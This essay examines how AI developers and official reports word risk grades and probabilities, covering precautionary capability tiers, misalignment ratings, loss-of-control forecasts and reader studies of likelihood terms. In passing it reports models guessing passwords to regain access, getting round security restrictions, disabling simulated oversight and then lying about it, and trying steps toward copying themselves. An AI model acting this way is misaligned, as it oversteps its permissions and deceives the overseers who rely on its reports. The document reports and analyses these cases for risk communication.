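### Acting as if the model had reached the tier

Both companies made a precautionary designation, which means treating a model as having reached a tier because tests could not rule it out. This decision about how to act can be right even when the model probably hasn't reached the tier. Suppose extra safeguards cost $50 million, and releasing a model without them would cause $10 billion of damage if the model had reached the tier. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance that it has is above 0.5 per cent, so a company could sensibly treat the model as High while being 95 per cent sure that it isn't.

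Readers can easily miss that a level was assigned as a precaution. OpenAI begins the relevant chapter of the Astra card by stating that the model "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, and uses the word "precautionarily" only in the detailed discussion. Anthropic includes the qualification in its summary of Opus 5, where it writes that it treats the model as having the capability.

Assigning a higher level as a precaution also gives a company less reason to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic explains that once it has the safeguards for a threshold, whether a model has crossed that threshold matters less, so the company may discuss the question in less detail. That is a reasonable use of testers' time, but it leaves outsiders unsure how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed. Precaution is also easiest when the safeguards already exist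 and a higher level would not delay a release.

### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI faced such a delay on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. The post contains no scores or probability.

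The phrase "cannot rule out" describes a limit of the evidence. Suppose every model with a dangerous ability passes a certain test, and half of the models without the ability pass it too. A model that fails doesn't have the ability. If a model passes, the chance that it has the ability depends on how likely the testers thought this was before the test. An initial estimate of 2 per cent rises to about 4 per cent, 30 per cent to about 46, and 80 per cent to about 89. In all three cases, the testers could truthfully say they "cannot rule out" the ability.

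Anthropic used to rely on tests of this kind for automated AI research, because a model that failed them almost certainly could not speed up research much. Opus 5 beats the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic can no longer use the tests to rule out a large speedup. In one task it made a program 449 times faster, while Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster.

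But Anthropic decided that Opus 5 had not crossed the research threshold, mainly because its staff had used the model heavily and it did not seem close to replacing them. Its internal measures also showed no lasting doubling in the pace of progress, though it publishes few of them, for competitive reasons. When the tests for biological weapons were inconclusive, Anthropic assumed as a precaution that the model had crossed the threshold, but for research it relied on its own judgement that the model had not. The difference is defensible, since researchers are well placed to notice whether a model can do their jobs, though outsiders have to trust their judgement.

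"Cannot rule out" is also hard to put in a headline. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) avoided the problem by putting OpenAI's action in the headline and the phrase in the text. Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) changed the phrase to "may hit", which sounds like a forecast, although the question was what an existing model could already do. An editor could also have written "OpenAI fears new AI can break into critical systems" or "No proof that new AI is dangerous, says OpenAI", and OpenAI's statement gave readers no way to tell which was closer to the truth. If the company had added that it thought Critical was more likely than not, or much less likely, one of those headlines would have been plainly wrong.

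### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI's wording grew firmer over the next few weeks. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra did meet it.

OpenAI's first piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

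Experts also watched Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any hints. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts found afterwards that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

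One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires a model to develop such attacks for "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes success against two but doesn't say how many would count as "many". The other definition covers new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have used a stricter standard for "fully hardened" than OpenAI did.

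OpenAI's decision still looks reasonable, because unaided attacks on current products are better evidence than scores on puzzles, and wrongly withholding the grade could do far more damage than wrongly assigning it. Many numbers support the "Critical" grade, but none of them is a cut-off or a probability, so another company with the same results might have stayed at "cannot rule out".

The weaker phrase was already useful, because OpenAI acted on it without waiting 25 days for a firmer grade. On 7 August the company paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for dangerous actions.

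On the day it declared Astra Critical, OpenAI also announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also added other layers of protection. Anyone who thought "Critical" described the risk remaining after safeguards would have found the two announcements contradictory.

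### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's grade for misalignment describes the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions, taking into account safeguards such as monitoring. In the Opus 5 card of 24 July 2026, Anthropic called this risk "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had already used "very low" for different levels of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the models of summer 2025 as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, also described the risk as very low, but noted that it was higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic disclosed these increases, but anyone who looked only at the grade would have missed them.

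The Opus 5 card reports that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's monitored responses involved attempts to get round security restrictions or, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately. That could still mean almost 100 attempts in a million responses. In one case, an early version of the model was logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic didn't regard such actions as a significant risk, because the model was trying to finish its task and showed no sign of wider plans. The card gives a rate for this misbehaviour but no probability for the serious harm whose risk it calls "very low".

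Anthropic carried over much of the grade from earlier models. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and no more worrying in its behaviour, so the risk had not increased. It had based Fable 5's grade partly on its assessment of Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, discusses the same practice for another model and argues that Anthropic's reassurance in places "outruns the evidence". METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, similarly concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported another "very low" grade, which it gave to the risk from automated research in February.

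Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised the misalignment grade to "low" in a report on all its models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. An article on the trading site Webull attributes it partly to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic noted that its models sometimes misbehave to complete difficult tasks, but this alone doesn't explain the new grade, because Anthropic had noted the same behaviour in an earlier assessment that ended in "very low".

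Greater uncertainty can justify a higher estimate of risk. Suppose a company puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1 per cent, then realises there is a one in five chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 2 per cent. Its overall estimate rises to 0.48 per cent, almost five times the original, even though its models are no more dangerous than before. But Anthropic also reported less confidence in its "low" grade for automated research and did not change that grade. Without percentages, readers cannot tell why Anthropic raised one grade because of doubt and not the other, or how large the step from "very low" to "low" was.

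A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the assessment for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters. A grade that accounts for safeguards can be wrong even if every capability test was accurate.

Anthropic used "low" again in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Someone comparing only the two Opus cards might think the new model caused the increase, although Anthropic had changed the grade weeks before releasing it. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a headline from the OECD's incident monitor, is open to a worse misreading. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk, but the headline could equally mean that it had made its models more dangerous.

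### An asteroid and a nuclear accident

Astronomers and nuclear regulators have changed grades with many more people watching. In late January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent. Because the asteroid was also big enough to devastate part of a city, astronomers raised it to level 3 on the Torino scale. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. By 24 February it had fallen to 0.004 per cent, and the asteroid was back at level 0.

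The asteroid's path never changed. Early observations fitted many orbits, so astronomers knew only that on the day in question the asteroid would be somewhere along a long line that included Earth. If the line is 100 Earth diameters long and every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth diameters and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. When the line shrinks again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero, but this doesn't mean the 3 per cent estimate was a mistake.

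The public could follow all this because astronomers published the percentage and the date along with the level. The level stayed at 3 while the chance tripled, so people learned more from the percentage. They could also learn from the scale's description of level 3 to expect a drop to 0.

On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake and tsunami, Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the Fukushima accident 4 on the INES scale. France's regulator publicly put it at 6 three days later. Japan raised its rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. By then, two official bodies had estimated the release at the equivalent of 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, and level 7 starts at tens of thousands. The Japanese regulator had also begun rating the reactors together as one accident instead of separately.

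Most of the material had escaped in March, and releases were much lower by the time the rating reached 7. But the jump from 5 to 7, the same level as Chernobyl, made it look as if the accident had suddenly got worse. Fortunately, the government had acted to protect people before the rating rose. On 12 March, when the official level was still 4, it ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave.

### Rules for provisional grades

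A provisional grade needs a date and a description of what it covers. "Very low, 24 July 2026, Claude Opus 5" and "low, 14 August 2026, all Anthropic models" are much harder to misread than "very low" and "low". Anthropic and the regulators at Fukushima both moved between rating one thing and rating several together. When a grade rises or falls because of such a move, it can look as if it changed for another reason.

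The organisation should also say in advance what would change the grade and when it will reassess it. For example, OpenAI could have written on 7 August (the figures are invented): "We think it likely (55–80%) that Astra has reached Critical. Our confidence is low because we have tested it for only a few days. We will confirm the grade if it breaks into two current, fully protected products without help, and we will report by 1 September." A range based on a few days' work would be rough, but officials would learn more from it than from "cannot rule out". Such a statement would also make it harder for the company to move the threshold after seeing the results.

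Companies should be especially careful when they already expect the next change to raise the level. That is common with capability tests, which show only the least a model can do. If OpenAI expected further tests to confirm that Astra was Critical, it already thought Critical was probable and should have said so.

Each change in level needs an explanation of whether the danger changed, or only the evidence or the grading method. The asteroid's level fell because the evidence improved. Fukushima's rose partly for the same reason, but also because the regulator changed what it was rating. Anthropic's "low" seems to reflect both new incidents and greater doubt, and the company could have said how much each contributed.

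It must also be possible to lower a grade. Astronomers routinely lower asteroid ratings, as they did for 2024 YR4, without causing a scandal. If laboratory studies showed that Astra gives novices little help with biological weapons, OpenAI should remove the precautionary High designation and publish the reason. If it never removes such designations, officials will eventually stop believing that "High" is informative about the model.

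## Writing the judgement into a government or international report

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their grades under their own names. A minister may instead read about AI risk in a single sentence of a long official report that dozens of people have drafted and reviewed. Four recent reports word such sentences very differently.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February, reviews the science of general-purpose AI for governments. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, covers subjects from farming to loss of control. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025, deals only with how AI will change hacking. The US Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 treats AI as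 one threat among many.

| | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood key | None in the chapters on future progress and loss of control | None | The UK yardstick, above the judgements |
| Confidence ratings | None in those chapters | None | None |
| Numbers | Some forecasts of progress; none for loss of control | Test scores and economic forecasts; none for loss of control | Only those in the key |
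| Time limit | 2030 for progress; none for loss of control | "Short", "medium" and "long" term for progress, without dates | 2027 |
| Disagreement | Opposing views, with no count of who holds them | Rival economic forecasts; no dissent within the panel | None |

According to Wang's *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026), the American assessment covers the coming year and groups AI with quantum computing in a section on technological challenges. Directive 203 requires the agencies that wrote the assessment to use its seven likelihood terms and state their confidence separately. But reviewers complained about other things. The National Interest (2026) praised the cyber analysis but said the assessment "hedges on the most pressing threats", including cyber operations already under way. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that it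 omits disinformation. A likelihood key can't help with a threat that the analysts don't discuss. NCSC also leaves out influence operations, and tells readers so at the start.

### Who has the last word

More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report*. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave "technical feedback only", whereas governments have to approve the summary of an IPCC report. The writers had full discretion over the text, and the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had ultimate responsibility for it. That discretion matters because the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose own products the report assesses.

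The General Assembly appointed the United Nations panel's 40 members for three years, and they serve as individuals. They had full discretion over their text. UN staff helped draft and edit it but took instructions on substance from the panel. The members first met in March 2026 and finished the text in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online.

The report was produced very quickly, and it contains errors as a result. The summary reads "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", while the body of the report limits the claim to the United States and gives the figure as "roughly 60%" and the year as 1940. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", when the panel presumably meant "unanimous". Since the panel missed these errors in plain statements of fact, it could easily also have missed a "may" that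 should have been "probably".

Neither international report attributes any judgement to a particular person. Bengio and colleagues state that their text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any writer, and the UN panel doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. That is reasonable for documents of this length, but it is also how Kent's Board came to approve "serious possibility" without agreeing on what it meant. The UN panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, and a note such as "six of the 40 members think this is overstated" (an invented example) would do that without requiring anyone to endorse the whole report.

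Officials should also be careful about treating the two reports as independent. Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel that wrote the second. At least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the first report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. A judgement that appears in both therefore has less support than it would if the reports were independent.

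NCSC names no authors and doesn't explain who approves its assessments. It draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence. The American assessment, by contrast, was publicly presented by a named official. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told a House committee that she was presenting the agencies' assessments and not her personal views. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) also describes the assessment as the insights of the entire intelligence community. Readers can therefore tell whose judgement it is, but not whether the agencies disagreed about AI before they settled on it.

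### What a key does for the British text

NCSC uses the yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction", as it did in the assessment's January 2024 predecessor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*. Readers can therefore convert its words into numbers. Fully automated, advanced cyberattacks are "unlikely" (about 25 to 35 per cent) by 2027. If defences lag or stay as they are, there is a "realistic possibility" (40 to almost 50 per cent) that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by then. A reader without the yardstick could easily take "realistic possibility" to mean one in ten.

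The key also makes mistakes visible. NCSC calls fully automated attacks unlikely, then immediately writes that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". But "unlikely" in the key means a 25 to 35 per cent chance, so there is the same chance that they won't need to. NCSC should have written that they will *likely* need to.

In another place the summary is firmer than the body. In the summary, a divide between well-defended and vulnerable systems is "almost certain", "making cyber security at scale increasingly important", whereas in the body AI is only "likely" to make it increasingly important. The first wording suggests a chance of at least 95 per cent, and the second means 55 to 75 per cent.

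Five of the six key judgements contain "almost certainly". NCSC can be this sure partly because the events it predicts are vague. One judgement is that insufficient cybersecurity will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, and it is hard to imagine what would prove that wrong. The forecast about fully automated attacks, which isn't among the key judgements, is much more useful because it could turn out false and a government would prepare differently if it did.

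The NCSC doesn't rate its confidence, although British intelligence has a three-level scale for this. The figure of 25 to 35 per cent could be based on intercepted plans or an educated guess, so a minister can't tell whether to plan around it or pay for more evidence first.

### Loss of control, "implausible" or "likely"

The first *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, described experts as divided on loss of control, with some finding it implausible and others likely. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They write that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention given how severe it could be.

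The new wording is more careful, but the two groups are no longer opposites. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could call loss of control implausible and still want governments to prepare for it, since the worst outcome is human extinction. "Likely" would have meant at least 55 per cent on the British and American probability scales. Comparing the editions doesn't show whether the worried experts became less worried during 2025 or only the phrasing improved.

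The 2026 wording also has no time limit, which alone could produce much of the disagreement. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of losing control is 1 per cent each year. The chance is then about 5 per cent over five years and about 53 per cent over 75 years (1 − 0.99⁷⁵). The same expert could answer "very unlikely" when thinking about 2030 and "more likely than not" when thinking about 2100.

Bengio and colleagues explain much better why experts disagree. Experts have different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to use those abilities against people's intentions, and where people will deploy them. There is some evidence on the first point. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But agents still fail at long tasks, and models can't reliably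 complete key steps towards copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems can't cause a loss of control, and that there isn't enough evidence to determine how today's behaviour will carry over to later systems.

An IPCC author with this material would have written "limited evidence, low agreement". That phrase gives no probability, but a minister could have used it to judge how far to trust any estimate from another source.

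The United Nations panel words the same risk more alarmingly, writing that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more agency. This gives the direction of the change but not the size of the risk, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent and a rise from 10 to 20 per cent are both a doubling. The panel's discussion of loss of control doesn't mention the experts who find the scenario implausible. Loss of control is also missing from the panel's seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, which include the labour market and AI's environmental effects. A reader might infer that the science is firmer on loss of control than on jobs, even though loss of control has never happened.

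### "Plausible" paths to 2030

The future of AI progress gets a different treatment. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They add four scenarios from the OECD:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
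| Progress slows | A useful assistant that struggles to learn new skills | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

These are good descriptions, and an official could use them to test whether a policy would work in all four futures. But "plausible" isn't on any of the official keys, and the scenarios cover almost everything that could happen. The statement would be true if each had a 25 per cent chance, or if one had an 85 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent each. A government deciding whether to retrain a million workers needs to know which is closer to the truth.

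In their introduction, the writers say that most experts expect AI to continue to improve, which counts against the first scenario, but that there is little consensus on which path is most likely. These statements are consistent because AI improves in the other three scenarios. However, a reader who turns straight to the scenarios sees nothing to indicate that any of them is more likely than another. The experts could have divided 100 points among the scenarios, as those in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues did among levels of harm. Their answers would have been informative even if they varied widely.

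Bengio and colleagues also use "plausible" for very different outcomes. They call it plausible that AI will keep improving at its present rate, which would surprise few people, and they write that some experts find human extinction from loss of control plausible.

The United Nations panel has nearly the opposite problem. Under the heading "possible" trajectories, it lists a short, a medium and a long term, ending with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration". It gives no dates and no alternative in which progress stalls. Kent kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, so the heading fits his usage. But the panel's main takeaway on the subject omits the word and describes the field as advancing "ultimately" to self-improving systems. Anyone who reads only the takeaway will think the panel has made a prediction.

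Numbers need the same care as words. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could reach roughly 3,000 times today's level if the trend continues. At their estimate of about fivefold growth a year, the first figure represents three years of growth (5³ = 125) and the second represents five (5⁵ = 3,125). The two figures probably start from different years, but readers have to work that out for themselves.

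### The loss-of-control sentence rewritten

A fuller version of the sentence about loss of control might read as follows. The survey, numbers and dates are illustrative.

> We think it very unlikely (0–10%) that, between January 2027 and December 2030, one or more AI systems will operate outside anyone's control for at least 30 days, despite attempts to stop them, and cause at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. We have low confidence in this estimate because no such event has happened and laboratory tests are a poor guide to how more capable systems will behave. Of the 40 experts we asked, 31 gave a figure. The median was 3%, half of the figures lay between 0.5% and 10%, and two were above 40%. The other nine thought no figure would be meaningful. We would raise our estimate if an AI system kept itself running on outside computers for a week while its developer tried to shut it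 down. We would lower it if the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete stopped growing for two years. We will review this judgement in January 2028.

This version is several times as long as the original. A summary could keep the first two sentences and the median. The likelihood term comes from the IPCC's scale, and confidence has its own sentence, as the American rules require. The two events that would change the estimate come from evidence in the 2026 report. In it, Bengio and colleagues discuss models' attempts to copy themselves and estimate that the length of software tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months.

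The rewritten event is narrower than the original. It excludes an AI system that escapes control but does no visible damage for years, although that may be one of the worst cases. Writers who worry about that case would have to define it as a separate event. Doing so would probably show that some of the experts had seemed to disagree because they were judging different events.

IPCC authors would raise a more basic objection, since their rules don't allow a likelihood term with so little evidence and agreement. A panel that accepts this rule could delete its own estimate, since it may not know how probable the event is, and keep the survey results, which show what experts believe.

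### Whether to print numbers at all

Many scientists would leave out the survey results too. Estimates are most reliable when there is a base rate, a record of how often similar events have happened. Loss of control has no base rate, so forecasters have to choose a comparison. They could use accidents with other new technologies, what happens to a species when a more capable one arrives, or past predictions of doom, and each would give a very different estimate.

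An average is also a poor summary when experts disagree widely. If half of them say 0.1 per cent and half say 40, the mean is about 20 per cent, which none of them believes. Once an official panel prints "20 per cent", newspapers will repeat it without the explanation. The British government already avoids figures for fear of false precision, even though it usually has better evidence for its judgements than anyone has about AI systems that don't exist yet.

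If a report gives no probability, readers will supply their own. A minister who reads that some experts think loss of control "sufficiently likely" to merit attention still has to decide how much money and political effort to devote to it, and can't do so without some idea of the odds. One minister may assume 1 per cent and another 30, and neither will know that they differ. The evidence for this comes from intelligence rather than AI reports, but there is little reason to think that ministers would be more consistent than the members of Kent's Board, who read different odds into a sentence they had written themselves. Bengio and colleagues want governments to act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of AI risks, but for loss of control they give only the severity.

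Bengio and colleagues also report probabilities for another event without precedent. A pilot study asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median forecast was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting in general. Bengio and colleagues give both figures without averaging them. It is hard to see why it would be irresponsible to report forecasts of loss of control in the same way.

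Using numbers also makes it possible to find mistakes, as it did with Friedman's security officials. In another survey in the 2026 report, experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI models would solve 75 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by 2030. Five months later, the United Nations panel reported a best score of 88 per cent on a set that includes harder problems. The experts seem to have been too cautious, and officials can now take that into account when they read their other forecasts. Officials can't check "plausible" in this way, because the word will have been correct whichever of the four scenarios comes true.

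A panel would find it hard to defend a single figure of its own for loss of control, because survey results depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. The Delphi study's definition of "catastrophic" was too broad to show what the experts feared, and people who think a risk is absurd may not bother to answer. The panel could much more easily defend reporting the spread of answers to a precisely worded question, as long as it describes who answered.

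The report should also include the number of experts who refused to give a figure. If nine of 40 think no figure would be meaningful, a minister learns something about the limits of the evidence. If 35 do, the panel has good grounds for leaving the numbers out and can give this as its reason.

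## Testing whether readers understand the words and levels

The rewritten sentence on loss of control puts "0–10%" right after "very unlikely". Psychologists have tested whether such additions help readers, using climate reports, intelligence reports, medical terms and an invented prize draw. Applying their results to AI labels therefore means extrapolating from other fields. In the basic test, people read a sentence from a report and say what probability they think its authors meant.

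### Thirteen sentences from a climate report

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave this test to 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois, 60 per cent of them students. Each person read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of them altered. For each sentence, they used a slider to mark the probability that the IPCC's authors most likely meant, then the lowest and highest they could have meant.

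One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's key by clicking a button. The other two groups saw percentages next to each likelihood word, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower part of it.

Having the key available made little difference. Only 6 per cent of people who had it gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the IPCC's band, compared with 3 per cent of those who didn't. This measure is strict, since an answer of "89 to 99" would fail. But even people's single best estimates fell outside the band 53 per cent of the time when the sentence had no numbers, and 41 per cent of the time when it did.

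| Term | IPCC band | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The typical reader was nearly right about the two upper terms but much less accurate about the lower two. When the terms appeared without numbers, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Even with numbers, the median for "very unlikely" was well above the IPCC's maximum for that term. Mistakes about the lower terms matter especially in AI reports, because most official estimates of catastrophe will use those terms.

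Readers' trouble with the lower terms may come partly from the wording of the test sentences. Budescu and colleagues needed more examples of these terms, so they rewrote four sentences that had originally used "likely" or "very likely". One became "it is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who loses track of the double negative will give the high probability that there *has* been warming, which pushes up the answers for "unlikely". All three sentences with "unlikely" were rewrites, but only one of the three with "very unlikely" was, and answers didn't differ systematically between sentences that used the same term. Double negatives therefore probably don't explain the whole result.

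People did respond to more precise numbers. When they saw the narrower percentages, 39 per cent of their ranges lay within the IPCC's bands, compared with 22 per cent when they saw the full ones. Budescu later advised the IPCC to let its authors write phrases such as "likely (65–75%)" when the evidence justified it. An AI panel whose experts all say between 1 and 3 per cent should likewise print "1–3%" after "very unlikely", because "0–10%" leaves out most of what they know.

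### The same test in 24 countries

Budescu and others repeated the experiment with 25 groups in 24 countries, using 17 languages. This time participants read eight sentences, with either a link to the key or the percentages in brackets. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that participants opened the key only about one time in eight. Participants' answers matched the IPCC's meaning 27 per cent of the time with the link and 40 per cent with the percentages in brackets.

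The great majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding the numbers to the sentences doubled the rate of correct answers for the most extreme terms to 40 per cent, which is still low given that the sentences contained the answer.

The IPCC's nested bands are probably part of the problem, particularly when a report prints only one end of each. Printing both ends adds three or four characters. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's answers were less bunched towards the middle when they saw "66–100%" instead of ">66%".

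### A table, a tooltip or brackets

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American key, whose bands don't overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports. Some saw no key. Others could click a link to a table, or hold the mouse over a word to see its range in a tooltip. The last group saw the range in brackets after the word.

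The main measure was how much a person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone says "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 per cent, and the official range is 5 to 20, the two ranges share 10 points. Together they cover 19 points, from 1 to 20, so the overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or 53 per cent.

| Format | Average overlap with the key | Best estimates inside the official band |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
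| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table and the tooltip helped so little mainly because people rarely used them. Only 47 per cent of those with the link to the table clicked on it, and they did so for an average of two statements out of eight. About the same share said they had used the tooltip, even though the instructions pointed it out. Even among people who used these aids at least once, the average overlap was 44 per cent for the table and 49 per cent for the tooltip, still far below the result for brackets.

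This is the best evidence for the dual format, and it counts against printing a key only once at the front of a report, as Britain's NCSC does in its assessment of AI and cyberattacks. The NCSC's readers are probably more diligent than volunteers in an online survey, but they are also busier, and many will see only a paragraph copied into an email.

However, the people who saw the range in brackets could copy "55–80%" from the sentence and get full marks without thinking about what it meant. The experiment doesn't show whether they would remember the range the next day or make a better decision because of it. An official could read "very unlikely (5–20%)", give the right number and still treat the risk as zero.

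Between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit encouraged analysts to put numbers beside its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues cite a report on this by Barnes, who promoted the practice in the unit. Analysts at first resisted the numbers, particularly percentages, because they might look like the product of a scientific calculation. The analysts got used to them, and Barnes thought the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements. This is one manager's account of his own project, but it suggests that the resistance can be overcome.

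### Why strong words lose their strength

In all these experiments, people gave the most extreme terms less extreme meanings than the authors intended. This may be partly because answers can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. Someone who thinks "almost certain" means 97 per cent can answer at most 3 points too high but up to 97 points too low, so careless answers pull the average towards the middle.

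People also bring their own meanings to these words. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, participants put "likely" at about 73 per cent when they read it in a sentence and 75 when they saw it alone. Both figures are further from 50 than 67.5, the centre of the American band. They also put "unlikely" further from 50 than its official definition does, at 29 and 22 per cent, so readers don't interpret every word as closer to 50 than it is defined. They seem to have a fairly settled idea of "likely", close to the 75 that Wark's analysts gave for "probably", and an official definition shifts it only a little.

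Readers make the largest proportional errors with terms for the lowest probabilities. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, pooled 24 studies of medical terms and found that people took "rare" to mean a 10 per cent risk on average. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects at most 1 patient in 1,000, so the average estimate is at least 100 times too high. If "very likely" describes a probability of 90 per cent, readers can overestimate it by at most a ninth, because no probability exceeds 100 per cent.

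An organisation could define the words as its readers already use them. To do this, researchers ask many people what number best fits each term. If as many people choose "likely" as "very likely" for 80 per cent, that number becomes the boundary between the two. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built sets of definitions this way and found that people understood them better than the official ones used in climate science and in American and British intelligence analysis.

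That result is not very surprising, since a key based on people's usage should do well when tested against it. Wintle and colleagues also found that the American key fitted the public's usage fairly well, so replacing it might help only modestly. The bigger problem is at the ends of the scale. If readers think "almost no chance" covers probabilities up to 8 per cent (an invented figure), a key built from their answers will have no separate word for 0.5 per cent.

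### What "unlikely" implies

Every official key in this field uses negative words for low probabilities. A 2025 article in *Nature Climate Change*, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, suggests that these words may "inadvertently sow doubt about their evidential and consensual base". A reader who sees that a very large rise in sea level is "unlikely" may conclude that the evidence for it is weak or that scientists disagree about it, even if the scientists agree that the chance is 15 per cent and have excellent evidence for that figure.

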